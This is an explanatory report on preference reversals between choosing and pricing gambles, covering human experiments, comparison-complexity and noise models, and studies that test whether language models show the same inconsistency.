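They began by removing the random offers. People chose between the two gambles in a pair and gave a cash equivalent for each. A random device then decided whether each person would play the gamble they had chosen or the one they had priced higher. Only the order of the two prices mattered, so nobody could gain by misstating a price. A person who broke the independence axiom might still want a mixture of the two gambles, but an opposite reversal would give her the same mixture as a standard one. The payment scheme therefore gave no obvious reason to favour either kind of reversal. Even so, 45% of all responses were standard reversals and only 4% were opposite ones. Most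 participants played for imaginary money, but the results were similar in a control group in which 15% of people would play for real money.

The researchers then looked for the source of the inconsistency. For each pair of gambles, they picked a sure amount, X, and asked people to choose between X and each gamble. They then examined the standard reversals in which X happened to lie between the two prices, about half of all standard reversals.

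The player who chose the P-bet priced it at $3.50 and the $-bet at $6. If X is $3.80, her prices imply that she prefers the $-bet to $3.80 and $3.80 to the P-bet. Her two extra choices can each confirm or contradict one of these preferences, which gives four possibilities. The last column shows how the 620 real cases divided among them.

| Her choices against $3.80 | Diagnosis | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
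| $-bet over cash, cash over P-bet | intransitive preferences | 10.0% |
| cash over both bets | $-bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| both bets over cash | P-bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| P-bet over cash, cash over $-bet | both mispriced | 18.4% |

In the first row, her prices agree with her choices between the bets and cash, so the reversal comes from her three choices, which form a circle. In the second row, she says the $-bet is worth $6 and then chooses $3.80 in cash over it. Overpricing of the $-bet, alone or together with underpricing of the P-bet, accounts for 84% of the cases.

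Intransitive preferences accounted for only one case in ten, which counts against regret theory as the main explanation. The experiment also had no random offers, so theories about random offers can't explain its results. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a failure of procedure invariance, and they favoured scale compatibility as the reason for it. They found a similar pattern with imaginary delayed payments. People often chose a smaller, sooner payment but put a higher price on a larger, later one, mostly because they overpriced the later payment.

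"Overpriced" means priced too high compared with the person's choices. The test can't show whether her choices or her prices are closer to what she really wants. The sorting leaves out reversals in which X fell outside the two prices, so cases with a wide gap between the prices were more likely to be included. Those may be the cases in which people overpriced the $-bet most. A careless answer to one question could also move a case from one row to another.

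Later evidence also points to overpricing. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that imprecise evaluations of the gambles, combined with a tendency to overprice, could explain how long people took to choose.

### Answers in probabilities instead of cash

If the $-bet gets a high price because both price and prize are in dollars, valuing the bets in a different unit should remove its advantage. Researchers can test this by asking for a probability equivalent, the probability at which a chance to win some fixed prize would be exactly as good as the gamble.

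Suppose the fixed prize is $40. The $-bet already pays $40, so its probability equivalent is 11.1% regardless of the weight on probability. The P-bet is as good as a 6.9% chance of $40 with the pricing weight of 0.9 from the formula above, and a 15.1% chance with the choice weight of 1.3. So if answering in probabilities makes people attend more to probability, the P-bet's probability equivalent should rise above the $-bet's, and standard reversals should become less common.

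If prominence alone caused reversals, standard reversals should instead continue, because probability would carry extra weight in choices but not in any matching task, whatever the units.

In an experiment that Braga reviews, Robin Cubitt, Alistair Munro and Chris Starmer compared valuations in money with valuations in probability. People who valued gambles in money showed the usual pattern. Others stated the chance of winning £10 that would be as good as each gamble, and they made the two kinds of reversal about equally often. Neither hypothesis alone fits both groups, because scale compatibility implies that opposite reversals should be more common when people answer in probabilities, while prominence implies that standard ones should be. Braga suggests that both effects occur and roughly cancel out in the probability task.

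Collins and James report a similar comparison for a P-bet with a 70% chance of $12 and a $-bet with a 25% chance of $40. In 2007, David Butler and Graham Loomes had used the same probabilities but doubled the prizes and set them in Australian dollars. The table shows reversals as a percentage of all choices between the two gambles.

| Experiment | Cash answers: standard / opposite | Probability answers: standard / opposite |
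|---|---|---|
| Butler and Loomes | 50 / 1 | 5 / 18 |
| Collins and James | 48 / 7 | 22 / 15 |

In both experiments, standard reversals fell sharply and opposite reversals became more common. By the end, opposite reversals were much more common than standard ones in one experiment and somewhat less common in the other.

In the usual random-offer procedure, subjects own a gamble and name a sum. Collins and James also ran a version in which each of their 60 subjects owned a sum and named the lowest chance of winning a prize for which they would give it up. A random number then set the chance on offer, and subjects swapped if it was higher than the one they had named. Across all five pairs of gambles, standard reversals fell from 45% to 17% of choices.

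That 17% understates how often people reversed, because the design could detect only one kind of reversal for each pair. The rate of standard reversals averaged 21% across the four pairs where they were possible. In the fifth pair, only opposite reversals were possible, and 52% of people made one.

A 70% chance of $12 is plainly better than a 62% chance of $12, so people should value it more. Subjects broke this sort of rule more often when they answered in probabilities than when they answered in cash. Collins and James conclude that fewer reversals need not mean more rational answers. The probability answers may simply resemble choices more closely.

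### Gambles that are hard to compare with cash

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024, updated October 2026) proposes that people have a single, stable preference but find some comparisons harder than others. Choosing between $4 for sure and an 8/9 chance of $4 is easy, but choosing is harder when each option is better in some respect, such as when one has a bigger prize and the other has better odds.

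They measure how easy it is to compare two options, x and y, with a ratio:

ease of comparison = |EU(x) − EU(y)| / d(x, y)

EU is expected utility, so the top of the fraction is the difference in value between the two options. The bottom measures how different the two options are. It is the average gap in utility between their outcomes when each option's outcomes are lined up from worst to best. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good at every point in the line-up, and it falls towards 0 as the trade-off gets harder.

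Suppose we compare each of our gambles with $3 in cash and, for simplicity, let utility equal money. The P-bet is worth 56 cents more than $3 on average, and its outcomes are on average $1.22 away from $3, so the ratio of the first amount to the second is 0.45. The $-bet is worth $1.44 more than $3 on average, but its outcomes are on average $6.78 away, so its ratio is only 0.21. This lower ratio makes the $-bet harder to compare with the cash, even though the difference in value is larger.

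The measure seems to capture difficulty. In a dataset of more than a million answers to nearly 10,000 questions about which gamble to choose, people who saw the same question twice changed their answer about 16% of the time when the ratio was highest and nearly 30% when it was lowest. This relationship remained after Shubatt and Yang controlled for estimated differences in value.

The next part of the model explains how difficulty affects prices. Suppose a person values a gamble using a price list, where each row offers a choice between the gamble and a different amount of cash. She knows how the amounts rank against each other, but has only a vague impression of where the gamble belongs among them. The vaguer her impression, the closer her best guess is to the middle of the list. If she has no idea, she puts the gamble exactly in the middle.

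Sensible prices range from $0 to $4 for the P-bet, with a middle of $2, and from $0 to $40 for the $-bet, with a middle of $20. The P-bet is fairly easy to compare with cash, so its price moves only slightly down towards the middle. The $-bet is hard to compare with cash, so its price moves up a lot. A direct choice between the two gambles involves no list, so there is no middle for the answer to move towards. The person may make mistakes, but she will pick the gamble she prefers more often than not. If she is somewhat cautious, that will tend to be the P-bet, which produces a standard reversal. In simulations with a wide range of settings, the model never produced an overall pattern of opposite reversals.

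If people value gambles as chances of winning $24 rather than as amounts of money, the distortion should reverse. A small chance of $23.50 is very similar to a small chance of $24, so it is easy to place on a list of chances of winning $24. A 94% chance of $4.75 is not easy to place, so its probability equivalent should shift upwards, towards the middle of the list.

Shubatt and Yang tested this online with 151 people, who could win real money. The P-bets offered a 98% chance of $4.50, a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 90% chance of $5. The $-bets offered a 23% chance of $19.50, a 21% chance of $21.25 and a 19% chance of $23.50. All six have expected values between $4.41 and $4.50. Each person made 16 choices and valued all six gambles, along with versions with prizes 60% larger. A random draw determined whether a person gave all her valuations in cash or as chances of winning $24.

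People chose the P-bets most of the time, but in all nine pairings of a P-bet with a $-bet, the $-bet had the higher median cash valuation. The differences ranged from 88 cents to $1.50, and six were statistically significant. When people answered in probabilities instead, the reversal disappeared in the aggregate. The P-bet had the higher median in all nine pairings, by between 27 and 32 percentage points, and every difference was significant.

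This result concerns averages and medians, so some individuals may still have reversed. The probability answers also look at least as distorted as the cash ones. An extra 27 percentage points of chance to win $24 is worth about $6.50 on average, which is more than the expected value of any of the original six gambles. The probability answers ranked the gambles in the same order as the choices did, but greatly exaggerated the difference. The model predicts a distortion in this direction. Shubatt and Yang don't recommend one method of asking over the other.

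They also asked people how uncertain they were about their valuations. Average uncertainty was 56% higher for the $-bets than for the P-bets when people answered in cash, but 16% lower when they answered in probabilities. Among people who answered in cash, the rate of standard reversals was 15.6 percentage points higher for those with above-median uncertainty than for the rest, but the evidence for this link is weak (p = 0.065). A parallel experiment on delayed payments with 152 people found a similar link (16.2 points, p = 0.042). There too, people tended to choose the smaller, earlier payment but put a higher cash value on the later one. This conflict disappeared in the aggregate when they answered in lengths of delay.

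Both this model and scale compatibility imply that the P-bet should gain when people answer in probabilities, so the disappearance of the reversal doesn't by itself favour this model. A further experiment with 302 people separates the two better. When people priced gambles in cash, they valued small chances of a prize above expected value and large chances below it. The simple weighting formula can't produce this, because a weight below 1 raises every gamble's price above its expected value. A pull towards the middle can, because it raises low values and lowers high ones. Shubatt and Yang then reversed the task, giving people a sure sum and asking what chance of the prize would be as good. The pattern flipped, as their model also implies.

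The model is weaker as an account of the original findings because it describes people working through a price list, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic's students simply named a price. To apply it to them, we have to suppose that they had a range in mind, perhaps from nothing up to the prize, and drifted towards the middle. This is close to the older idea that they started from the prize and didn't come down far enough. Both ideas predict too high a price for a $-bet, but for a P-bet, starting from the prize should make the price slightly too high, while drifting towards the middle should make it slightly too low.

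## Do language models choose one gamble and price the other higher?

Language models did this in the only experiment so far that tests it directly. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, posted on the forum LessWrong in spring 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models often chose the safer P-bet but put the higher price on the riskier $-bet, and they made the opposite reversal much less often. All four were less inconsistent when set to reason more before answering, but a lot of inconsistency remained.

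The author preregistered the study but describes the preprint as a work in progress and has asked readers to criticize the method. No replication seems to have appeared.

### How the experiment worked

The main test used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a P-bet and a $-bet. The largest prize in a pair ranged from $10.04 to $32.65. In some pairs the two bets had nearly equal expected values, and in others either the P-bet or the $-bet had a modestly higher expected value.

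Eight more pairs served as dominance checks, in which one gamble was plainly better than the other. A model that gave contradictory answers on these pairs would probably be bad at comparing gambles in general, and its reversals on the main pairs would mean little.

For every pair, the author asked the model which gamble it preferred and, in two further questions, what selling price it would put on the P-bet and on the $-bet. Each question went in a separate call, so the model could not set its prices to match its choice.

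Because the calls were separate, no model gave all three answers in one conversation, whereas people in the earlier experiments gave all three. The study instead compares how a model tends to choose with how it tends to price, and calculates how often the two would conflict.

Models can answer the same question differently from one call to the next, so the author asked each question ten times. The total multiplies out as follows:

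4 models × 2 reasoning settings × 3 prompt formats × 36 pairs × 3 questions × 10 samples = 25,920 calls

That makes 864 combinations of model, setting, format and pair, or "cells", with 30 calls in each. The main results use only one prompt format and leave out the dominance checks, so each percentage for a reasoning setting is an average over 112 cells (4 models × 28 pairs), or 3,360 calls.

This primary format had neutral wording and decimal probabilities. In a second format, the probabilities were presented as fractions in a bulleted list. The third had decimals but framed the choice in terms of ownership, to match the selling-price questions.

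Technical problems are unlikely to have produced the result. The experiment balanced the order of the two gambles and interleaved calls to the four providers so that a temporary fault would not affect only one condition. All the planned calls went through, and no model refused outright. Only nine answers were unreadable, and these were not requested again.

### From thirty answers to an inconsistency rate

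Two numbers summarise each cell. The first, p, is the share of the ten choices that went to the P-bet. The second, q, compares the ten prices for the P-bet with the ten for the $-bet. It is the share of the 100 possible pairs in which the P-bet's price is higher, with each tie counted as half.

The inconsistency rate is the probability that an independently drawn choice and pair of prices rank the two gambles differently:

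inconsistency rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term is the rate of standard reversals, and the second is the rate of opposite reversals. The overall rate is 0 if choices and prices always give the same ranking and 1 if they always give opposite rankings.

Suppose a model chooses the P-bet in eight of ten calls, so p = 0.8. The $-bet has the higher price in 60% of price pairs, the P-bet has the higher price in 30%, and the two prices tie in 10%. Half of the ties count toward the P-bet, so q = 0.35. The standard part is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 and the opposite part is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, so the inconsistency rate is 0.59.

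This calculation assumes that choices and prices are independent. That is true of separate calls, but might not be if the model answered all three questions together. In conversations where it was more likely to choose the P-bet, it might also price the P-bet higher. The study therefore also reports a lower bound, |p − q|, which is the least disagreement that any pairing of the answers could produce. In the example, this is 0.45.

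For example, suppose the model chooses the P-bet in 80 of 100 conversations and prices it higher in 35. Even if all 35 are among the 80, the model chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher in the remaining 45, so 45 is the minimum number of such reversals. The same reasoning gives an upper limit, which the study does not use.

| Out of 100 conversations | Independent answers | Best possible match | Worst possible match |
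|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses P-bet, prices P-bet higher | 28 | 35 | 15 |
| Chooses P-bet, prices $-bet higher | 52 | 45 | 65 |
| Chooses $-bet, prices P-bet higher | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| Chooses $-bet, prices $-bet higher | 13 | 20 | 0 |
| Total disagreement | 59 | 45 | 85 |

So a model with these tendencies could reverse in anywhere from 45% to 85% of conversations if it answered all three questions in each.

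The gap between p and q also appears in research on people. O'Donoghue and colleagues discuss the same comparison, between the share of people who choose the safer of two lotteries and the share who value it more highly.

### What the models did

These are the averages for the primary format across the four models:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
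| Standard reversals | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Opposite reversals | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The total for the lowest setting is less informative than it looks, because a model that chose by tossing a coin would have an inconsistency rate of 50% whatever prices it gave. But coin-tossing would not favour one kind of reversal over the other, and standard reversals were about four times as common as opposite ones at the lowest setting and nearly five times as common at the highest. The lower bound also suggests that the reversals are not just random, although with only ten answers to each question, chance alone can produce some gap between p and q.

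As shares of all answers, these figures are not far from the 45% and 4% that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in people. But in their study each person gave all three answers, so the percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

The higher reasoning setting cut the inconsistency rate by 17.7 percentage points but the lower bound by only 7.1. The other 10.6 points came from the part of the rate above the lower bound, which shrinks when a model gives the same answer more reliably, even if its choices and prices still favour different gambles. So more of the drop came from steadier answers than from closer agreement between choices and prices.

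The same averages show that in some cells the models priced the P-bet higher more often than they chose it, the reverse of the usual mismatch. In any cell, the rate of standard reversals minus the rate of opposite ones equals p − q, so p − q averaged 29.4 points at the lowest setting and 20.1 at the highest. The lower bound, which ignores the sign of the gap, was larger than this average at both settings, so p − q must have been negative in some cells. These cells account for about 2.4 points of the lower bound at the lowest setting and 3.5 at the highest. Better matching of answers could therefore have avoided most of the opposite reversals at the lowest setting.

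Inconsistency fell in all four models at the highest setting, but the rate remained substantial in each. It fell the most in Claude Opus 4.7 and the least in GPT-5.5.

The models were rarely inconsistent on the dominance checks, so they could evidently tell which gamble was better when one had a clear advantage. They contradicted themselves mainly when they had to weigh a better chance against a bigger prize, which makes simple incompetence a poor explanation. But the checks are much easier than the main pairs, so they can't show that a model prices a difficult gamble carefully.

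### When the two prices are equal

The rule for ties creates a problem that could change the size of the effect. Take an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32, which both have an expected value of $8. Suppose a model prices both at exactly $8 and always takes the safer one when it has to choose. This is not irrational, because the model is indifferent between the gambles and can pick either.

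The formula nevertheless gives this model an inconsistency rate of 50%, because its prices always tie (q = 0.5) and it always chooses the P-bet (p = 1). The whole 50% counts as standard reversals, and the lower bound is also 50%. The preprint also treats prices within 25 cents of each other as tied, which prevents small rounding differences from counting as preferences but applies the tie rule to more pairs.

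When language models choose between a gamble and a sure amount, they seem to mostly follow expected value and lean towards the sure amount when the expected values are equal. In the choices recorded in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash took the gamble 96.9% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 5.6% of the time when it had the lower. When the two were equal, it took the gamble in 26.4% of 572 trials. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 were 99.2%, 2.6% and 27.8%.

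GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, did the same more sharply. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens of a made-up currency and a sure number of tokens, which varied in whole steps. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated certainty equivalent was 9.5, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98, meaning it gambled when the sure amount was 9 and took the sure amount at 10, the gamble's expected value.

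Tied prices could explain some of the inconsistency in the 2026 result, because each tie counts as half an inconsistency, whichever gamble the model chooses. To produce the whole 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting, about 97% of price comparisons would have to be ties. This is hard to believe, because pairs with unequal expected values were deliberately included. At the highest setting, ties in about 61% of comparisons would be enough to explain all the inconsistency. That is still a lot, but the averages don't rule it out, and a model that works out expected values carefully will produce more ties than one that guesses.

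A model that prices bets at expected value but chooses the safer one would also make some genuine reversals. If the $-bet's expected value is $9 and the P-bet's is $8, it would price the $-bet a dollar higher but choose the P-bet, which no single utility function allows. The averages published in the post combine these pairs with the near-equal ones. Separating them would show how many of the reversals are real contradictions.

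### Imaginary sales and bundled settings

All the prices were hypothetical selling prices, so the models had no incentive to state their true minimum. Buying prices might give a different result, as they did with people.

The reasoning settings are also hard to interpret. Each provider decides what its settings do, and moving from the lowest to the highest may change several things at once, including the length of the answer. On the main pairs in the primary format, the average visible answer grew from 47.3 to 452.4 tokens (the words and pieces of words that models produce). Gemini's inconsistency also fell, even though its average answer shortened slightly, from 52.1 tokens to 47.9. The other three models' answers must therefore have grown from about 46 tokens to almost 590 on average.

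The ranking of the four models by improvement shows little about which is best at reasoning, because the settings differ between providers. The "lowest" setting might mean no hidden reasoning for one model and some for another. The experiment can show that changing a provider's setting changed the answers, but not which part of the change was responsible.

### A smaller model that gave both choices and prices

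At least one earlier paper, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025), collected both choices and prices from a model over the same range of gambles. The model was Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which is small and has internal activity that researchers can inspect. The aim was to find a steering vector rather than to look for reversals. A steering vector is a set of numbers that makes the model more or less willing to take risks when added to its internal activity.

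Every gamble could pay $100, $50 or nothing, and only the probabilities varied. To get prices, Zhu and colleagues told the model it had $100 in capital and asked for the most it would pay to play. They called the answer a certainty equivalent, but in this report's terms it is a buying price.

For the choices, they showed the model two gambles, kept the one it chose and replaced the other with a new one drawn at random. The model then chose again, with no record of its earlier choices, and so on for 3,000 rounds. Gambles that the model liked tended to stay for more rounds, so the record of kept gambles formed a map of its preferences. If the model's choices follow the rule that the method assumes, the map gives the odds that it will choose one gamble over another. If one gamble has twice the density of another on the map, the model should choose it two-thirds of the time when offered both.

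The map from choices showed gradual differences between gambles, while the map from prices was coarser. Zhu and colleagues did not calculate a reversal rate, which is how often the two maps would rank a pair of gambles differently.

They did compare the two methods inside the model, using a regression for each method to find the pattern of internal activity that best predicted its results. Both regressions used the same activity, so any difference between the patterns came from the difference between choices and prices. The correlation between the two patterns was −0.63 in the model's first layer, 0.04 in layer 10, 0.48 in layer 25 and 0.64 in layer 41. The patterns for choices and prices were therefore similar in the later layers, but not the same.

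Zhu and colleagues also used both patterns as steering vectors on four choices between a gamble and a sure amount, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain. Adding either pattern made the model more willing to gamble, and subtracting it made the model less willing. Since a pattern derived only from prices could change choices, the result suggests that pricing and choosing share some internal processing. The model may still rank gambles differently in the two tasks.

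One could in principle count reversals in these data, since the range includes pairs such as a 90% chance of $50 and a 45% chance of $100, which make a reasonable P-bet and $-bet. But only the price question mentions $100 in capital. Prizes of up to $100 are also large compared with that capital, so Lewandowski's loophole for buying prices applies. For instance, a player with $100 and a logarithmic utility function slightly prefers a 53% chance of $100 to a 90% chance of $50, but would pay at most $40.80 for the first and up to $43.46 for the second. Opposite reversals in the Gemma data would therefore prove little. Standard reversals would be better evidence, unless the missing $100 in the choice question explained them.

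### Experiments with only choices or only prices

Other studies have measured one side of the comparison. They can't show a reversal, but they give some idea of what to expect.

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) asked GPT-4o to state its certainty equivalent for each of a series of gambles. The answers were almost the same as the gambles' expected values. If the models in the 2026 study priced gambles this way, they would have given nearly the same price to both gambles in many of the near-equal pairs.

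Even within this kind of task, asking for the certainty equivalent directly produced more stable answers than inferring it from choices. An earlier method by Ross and colleagues had the model accept or reject seven sure amounts, then a second, finer set, and took the midpoint between acceptance and rejection as the certainty equivalent. With this method, GPT-4o often misread the size of the amounts when a gamble had a negative expected value. When given a personality to adopt, it sometimes accepted or rejected every amount.

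Expected value can't fully explain how models set prices. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) asked 28 models to bid for the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands on a particular side and the prize doubles with every toss. The game's expected payoff is infinite, but most models offered a finite sum, as people do. The resemblance to people was partly superficial, because the models did not respond to changes in the game as a person would.

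In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by average return and how much that return varied. All twelve were risk-averse, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. They rarely preferred an investment that was worse in both respects. This fits the low inconsistency on the dominance checks in the other 2026 study, and it shows that models can be consistent within a single task.

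Buchanan and Foster also found that moving an option to a different position could change how strongly a model favoured it, as could adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others. These changes seldom altered which option the model favoured most, except when it was close to indifferent. Models may well be close to indifferent between P-bets and $-bets with nearly equal expected values, so small differences in presentation could matter more for these pairs than for most choices.

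Some researchers assume that a model's choices and valuations agree, which is what a reversal experiment would test. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a single utility function to answers from ten established choice tasks and several new ones. It treats each row of a price list as a choice between two options. This is a sensible way to combine the data, but it does not allow a model to have different preferences when choosing and when naming a price.

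### Newer models

Providers have since replaced several of the models in the 2026 study. Mikaelson and colleagues tested some of the successors in November 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with a later version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. They found that newer models were generally more stable and closer to maximising expected value. They think moving closer to expected value may have made the models more stable, since a model that calculates the answer should get the same result however someone phrases the question.

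One test varied the wording, the order of the options and the form of the answer. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed. Opus 5's shifted by about 1.5 tokens, on a gamble worth 10 on average, depending on whether it saw all eleven sure amounts together (a price list) or one at a time (a series of separate choices). This is the closest the benchmark comes to comparing choice with valuation.

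Opus 5 was also more cautious when it decided for a person, with a certainty equivalent of 7.98 tokens, compared with 9.10 when it decided for itself. If a choice question and a price question imply different owners of the winnings, that difference alone could therefore produce a mismatch, which is a good reason to include an ownership format like the one in the 2026 study.

Mikaelson and colleagues' tests don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash still reverse. If the two models also price gambles at expected value, their choices and prices should agree whenever the expected values clearly differ. But the gambles all had even odds and a sure amount as the alternative. No test required a model to choose between a likely, modest prize and an unlikely, large one, or to name a selling price.

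GPT-5.5 is a reason for caution. By the same measure, GPT-5.1 had a certainty equivalent of 9.29 and GPT-5.6 had one of 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as perfect risk neutrality because of the whole-token steps. GPT-5.5 came between these two versions, so it was probably close to risk-neutral on such gambles too. Yet its choices and prices disagreed substantially, and extra reasoning helped it less than it helped the other three models.

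A straightforward repeat of the experiment might also run into refusals. Opus 5.5, the next model in the Claude line, refused to answer Mikaelson and colleagues' questions at a very high rate. The four models in the 2026 study never refused outright, so the study needed no rule for counting a gamble that a model would neither choose nor price.

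## Could random variation in the answers explain the result?

Random variation could explain some of the result, and in principle even the surplus of standard over opposite reversals. People and models both give different answers when asked the same question again, so someone who always slightly preferred the P-bet would sometimes choose the $-bet, or price it higher, by accident. Experiments with repeated questions suggest that such accidents are far from enough to explain the usual pattern in people, but the published averages for models don't show whether the same is true of them.

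### How noise can favour one kind of reversal

Suppose the P-bet is always worth $3.50 to a player and the $-bet is always worth $3.00. When she chooses, she judges the 50-cent difference with a random error that follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of the error's typical size) of 50 cents. She therefore picks the P-bet 84% of the time. Pricing is harder for her, so the error in the difference between her two prices has a standard deviation of $1.50, and she prices the P-bet higher only 63% of the time.

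If the errors in the two tasks are independent, she makes a standard reversal 31% of the time (0.84 × 0.37) and an opposite reversal 10% of the time (0.16 × 0.63). Standard reversals are about three times as common, even though her preferences never change and her errors aren't biased towards either gamble. This happens because her prices are noisier than her choices, and more noise brings her answers closer to 50/50.

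The direction of the asymmetry depends on which gamble she prefers and which task is noisier:

| Gamble she prefers by 50 cents | Noisier task | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | pricing | 31% | 10% |
| P-bet | choice | 10% | 31% |
| $-bet | pricing | 10% | 31% |
| $-bet | choice | 31% | 10% |

Noise can also make transitive preferences look circular. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, give an example with 100 identical people who choose each bet half the time when offered both. They value both bets at the same sure sum, but their choices between the $-bet and cash are more erratic. If an experimenter offers a somewhat larger sum, they take it over the P-bet 93% of the time but choose the $-bet over it 27% of the time. About 12 people will then make the circular choices that match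 a standard reversal, and about three will make the opposite circle. An experimenter using a standard statistical test would take this difference as evidence that the preferences really are circular.

### The same side of one half

O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of choices and valuations are possible if preferences are stable and only the answers are noisy. In the simplest version of their model, a person compares a gamble with a sure sum, y. The gamble has a fixed value to her, y*. When she chooses, she acts as if its value were y* plus a random error, and when she values it, she states y* plus another random error. The errors in the two tasks can differ in size.

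If the errors only have to average zero, almost any combination of answers is possible, because a few large errors in one direction can balance many small ones in the other. The random-error model makes a useful prediction only if the errors are also symmetric, meaning that an error of a given size is equally likely in either direction. The respondent then chooses the option they truly prefer at least half the time, and their valuations also favour it at least half the time.

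The same rule applies when the player above prices two gambles separately. As in the model study, p is the probability of choosing the P-bet and q is the probability of pricing it higher. With stable preferences and symmetric noise, p and q must both be above one half or both be below it. Her values, p = 0.84 and q = 0.63, meet this condition. If q were 0.37 instead, symmetric noise could not explain her answers.

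This is a much weaker requirement than p = q, the standard test in earlier research. The two probabilities must be equal if the noise is identical in both tasks, but there is little reason to expect identical noise. If the noise is bell-shaped and differs in size between the tasks, p and q are equal only when she is indifferent.

The assumption of symmetry excludes some plausible errors. Loomes and Pogrebna report that MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that people who are unsure what a gamble is worth have more room to overstate the value of a $-bet. A price of $15 is too high for most people for a one-in-nine chance of $40, but it isn't absurd, as it would be for a chance of $4. Such errors push prices in one direction, so they are a bias as well as noise. Shubatt and Yang's account, in which uncertain valuations move towards the middle of a price list, also relies on bias.

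### Why groups are harder to test

Most experiments report results for a group, and a group can break the rule even if every member obeys it. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer the P-bet and always choose it, but their prices are so erratic that only half of them price it higher. The other 40 prefer the $-bet and always price it higher, but they choose at random. The group then chooses the P-bet 80% of the time and prices it higher only 30% of the time.

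O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore tested for stable preferences under three sets of assumptions. The weakest requires only that each person's noise is symmetric, which allows groups like this one. The next adds that people's noise is unrelated to their preferences, which rules this group out. The strongest also requires preferences to be spread symmetrically around the average, so the rule for an individual must also hold for the group.

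They applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments. Of these, 314 came from 42 studies of preference reversals, and nine compared single choices with price lists. On average, about 100 people answered each task. In 72% of the experiments, more people chose the safer option than valued it more highly, and the traditional test found a statistically significant difference in this direction in 56%.

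| Assumptions, besides stable preferences | Experiments outside the allowed region | Outside it with statistical confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 11% | 3% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | 16% | 9% |
| Both of these, plus symmetric preferences | 45% | 20% |

The last column is lower because a result can fall outside the region by chance. For the strongest assumptions, O'Donoghue and colleagues counted a result only if the two percentages were on opposite sides of 50% and each differed significantly from 50%.

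They conclude that most of these experiments are consistent with stable preferences. But they acknowledge that the test often misses real instability, so people's preferences may still have been unstable. If the strongest assumptions held in every experiment, the test should reject no more than about 5% of the experiments by chance, but it rejected 20%. Either preferences were unstable in some experiments or some of the other assumptions were wrong. Under the weakest assumptions, the test rejected 3%, which could easily be due to chance.

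### When the same people answer both questions

O'Donoghue and colleagues also reanalysed 424 experiments from two recent projects in which the same people made choices and gave valuations, with 68,448 pairs of answers. Linking each person's answers allows a more demanding test.

Some people value a gamble at almost exactly the sum they are later offered for it. If that sum is below the average valuation, some of them probably undervalued the gamble by accident, so they should choose the gamble more than half the time. But they chose the sum, the safer option, 55% of the time.

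The experiments formed 84 groups, each with one valuation question and several related choices. Assuming that preferences and noise both follow bell curves, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated the average preference in the choice and valuation tasks and tested whether the two averages were equal. They rejected equality in 77% of the groups with one statistical method and 82% with another. The difference had no consistent direction across the 84 groups. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of groups by the first method and 48% by the second.

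This doesn't refute the classic pattern, because none of these people put separate cash prices on two gambles. They stated, for example, what prize would make one gamble as good as another. The results also varied with the options. Choices tended to be more cautious than valuations when the options were a sure sum and a two-outcome gamble, and less cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. When both options were two-outcome gambles, neither choices nor valuations tended to be more cautious overall.

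Choices were also relatively more cautious when the riskier option had a much lower chance of winning than the safer one. P-bets and $-bets usually differ in this way. For example, in the pair with prizes of $4 and $40, the $-bet is one-eighth as likely to win. The data therefore fit the usual direction of reversals better than the overall average suggests.

Some of the rejections may reflect the assumption that answers follow a bell curve, since the valuations were noticeably skewed, with a median $2.77 above the average. The estimates also suggest that choices varied about twice as much as valuations, so we can't assume pricing is always the noisier task.

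### Asking the same question many times

Loomes and Pogrebna reduced the noise by repeating their questions. In their main experiment, 184 people each chose eight times between a P-bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a $-bet with a 25% chance of £50. They also chose four times between each bet and each of a range of sure sums. From these choices, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sum that each person would choose over each bet half the time.

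The same people also valued each bet directly four times, using a slider and the random-offer procedure. The instructions didn't mention buying, selling or prices, to keep the task as close to choosing as possible. If symmetric noise caused the reversals, taking the median of each person's four valuations of a bet should have removed many of the reversals.

| How they valued the bets | Standard reversals (people) | Opposite reversals (people) |
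|---|---|---|
| Inferred from repeated choices against cash | 12 | 1 |
| Median of four direct valuations | 117 | 1 |

Of the 117 people who made a standard reversal with their direct valuations, 102 had chosen the P-bet all eight times. For 85 of them, the median valuation of the $-bet was above £12, the most that the P-bet could pay. This is very hard to explain as occasional slips.

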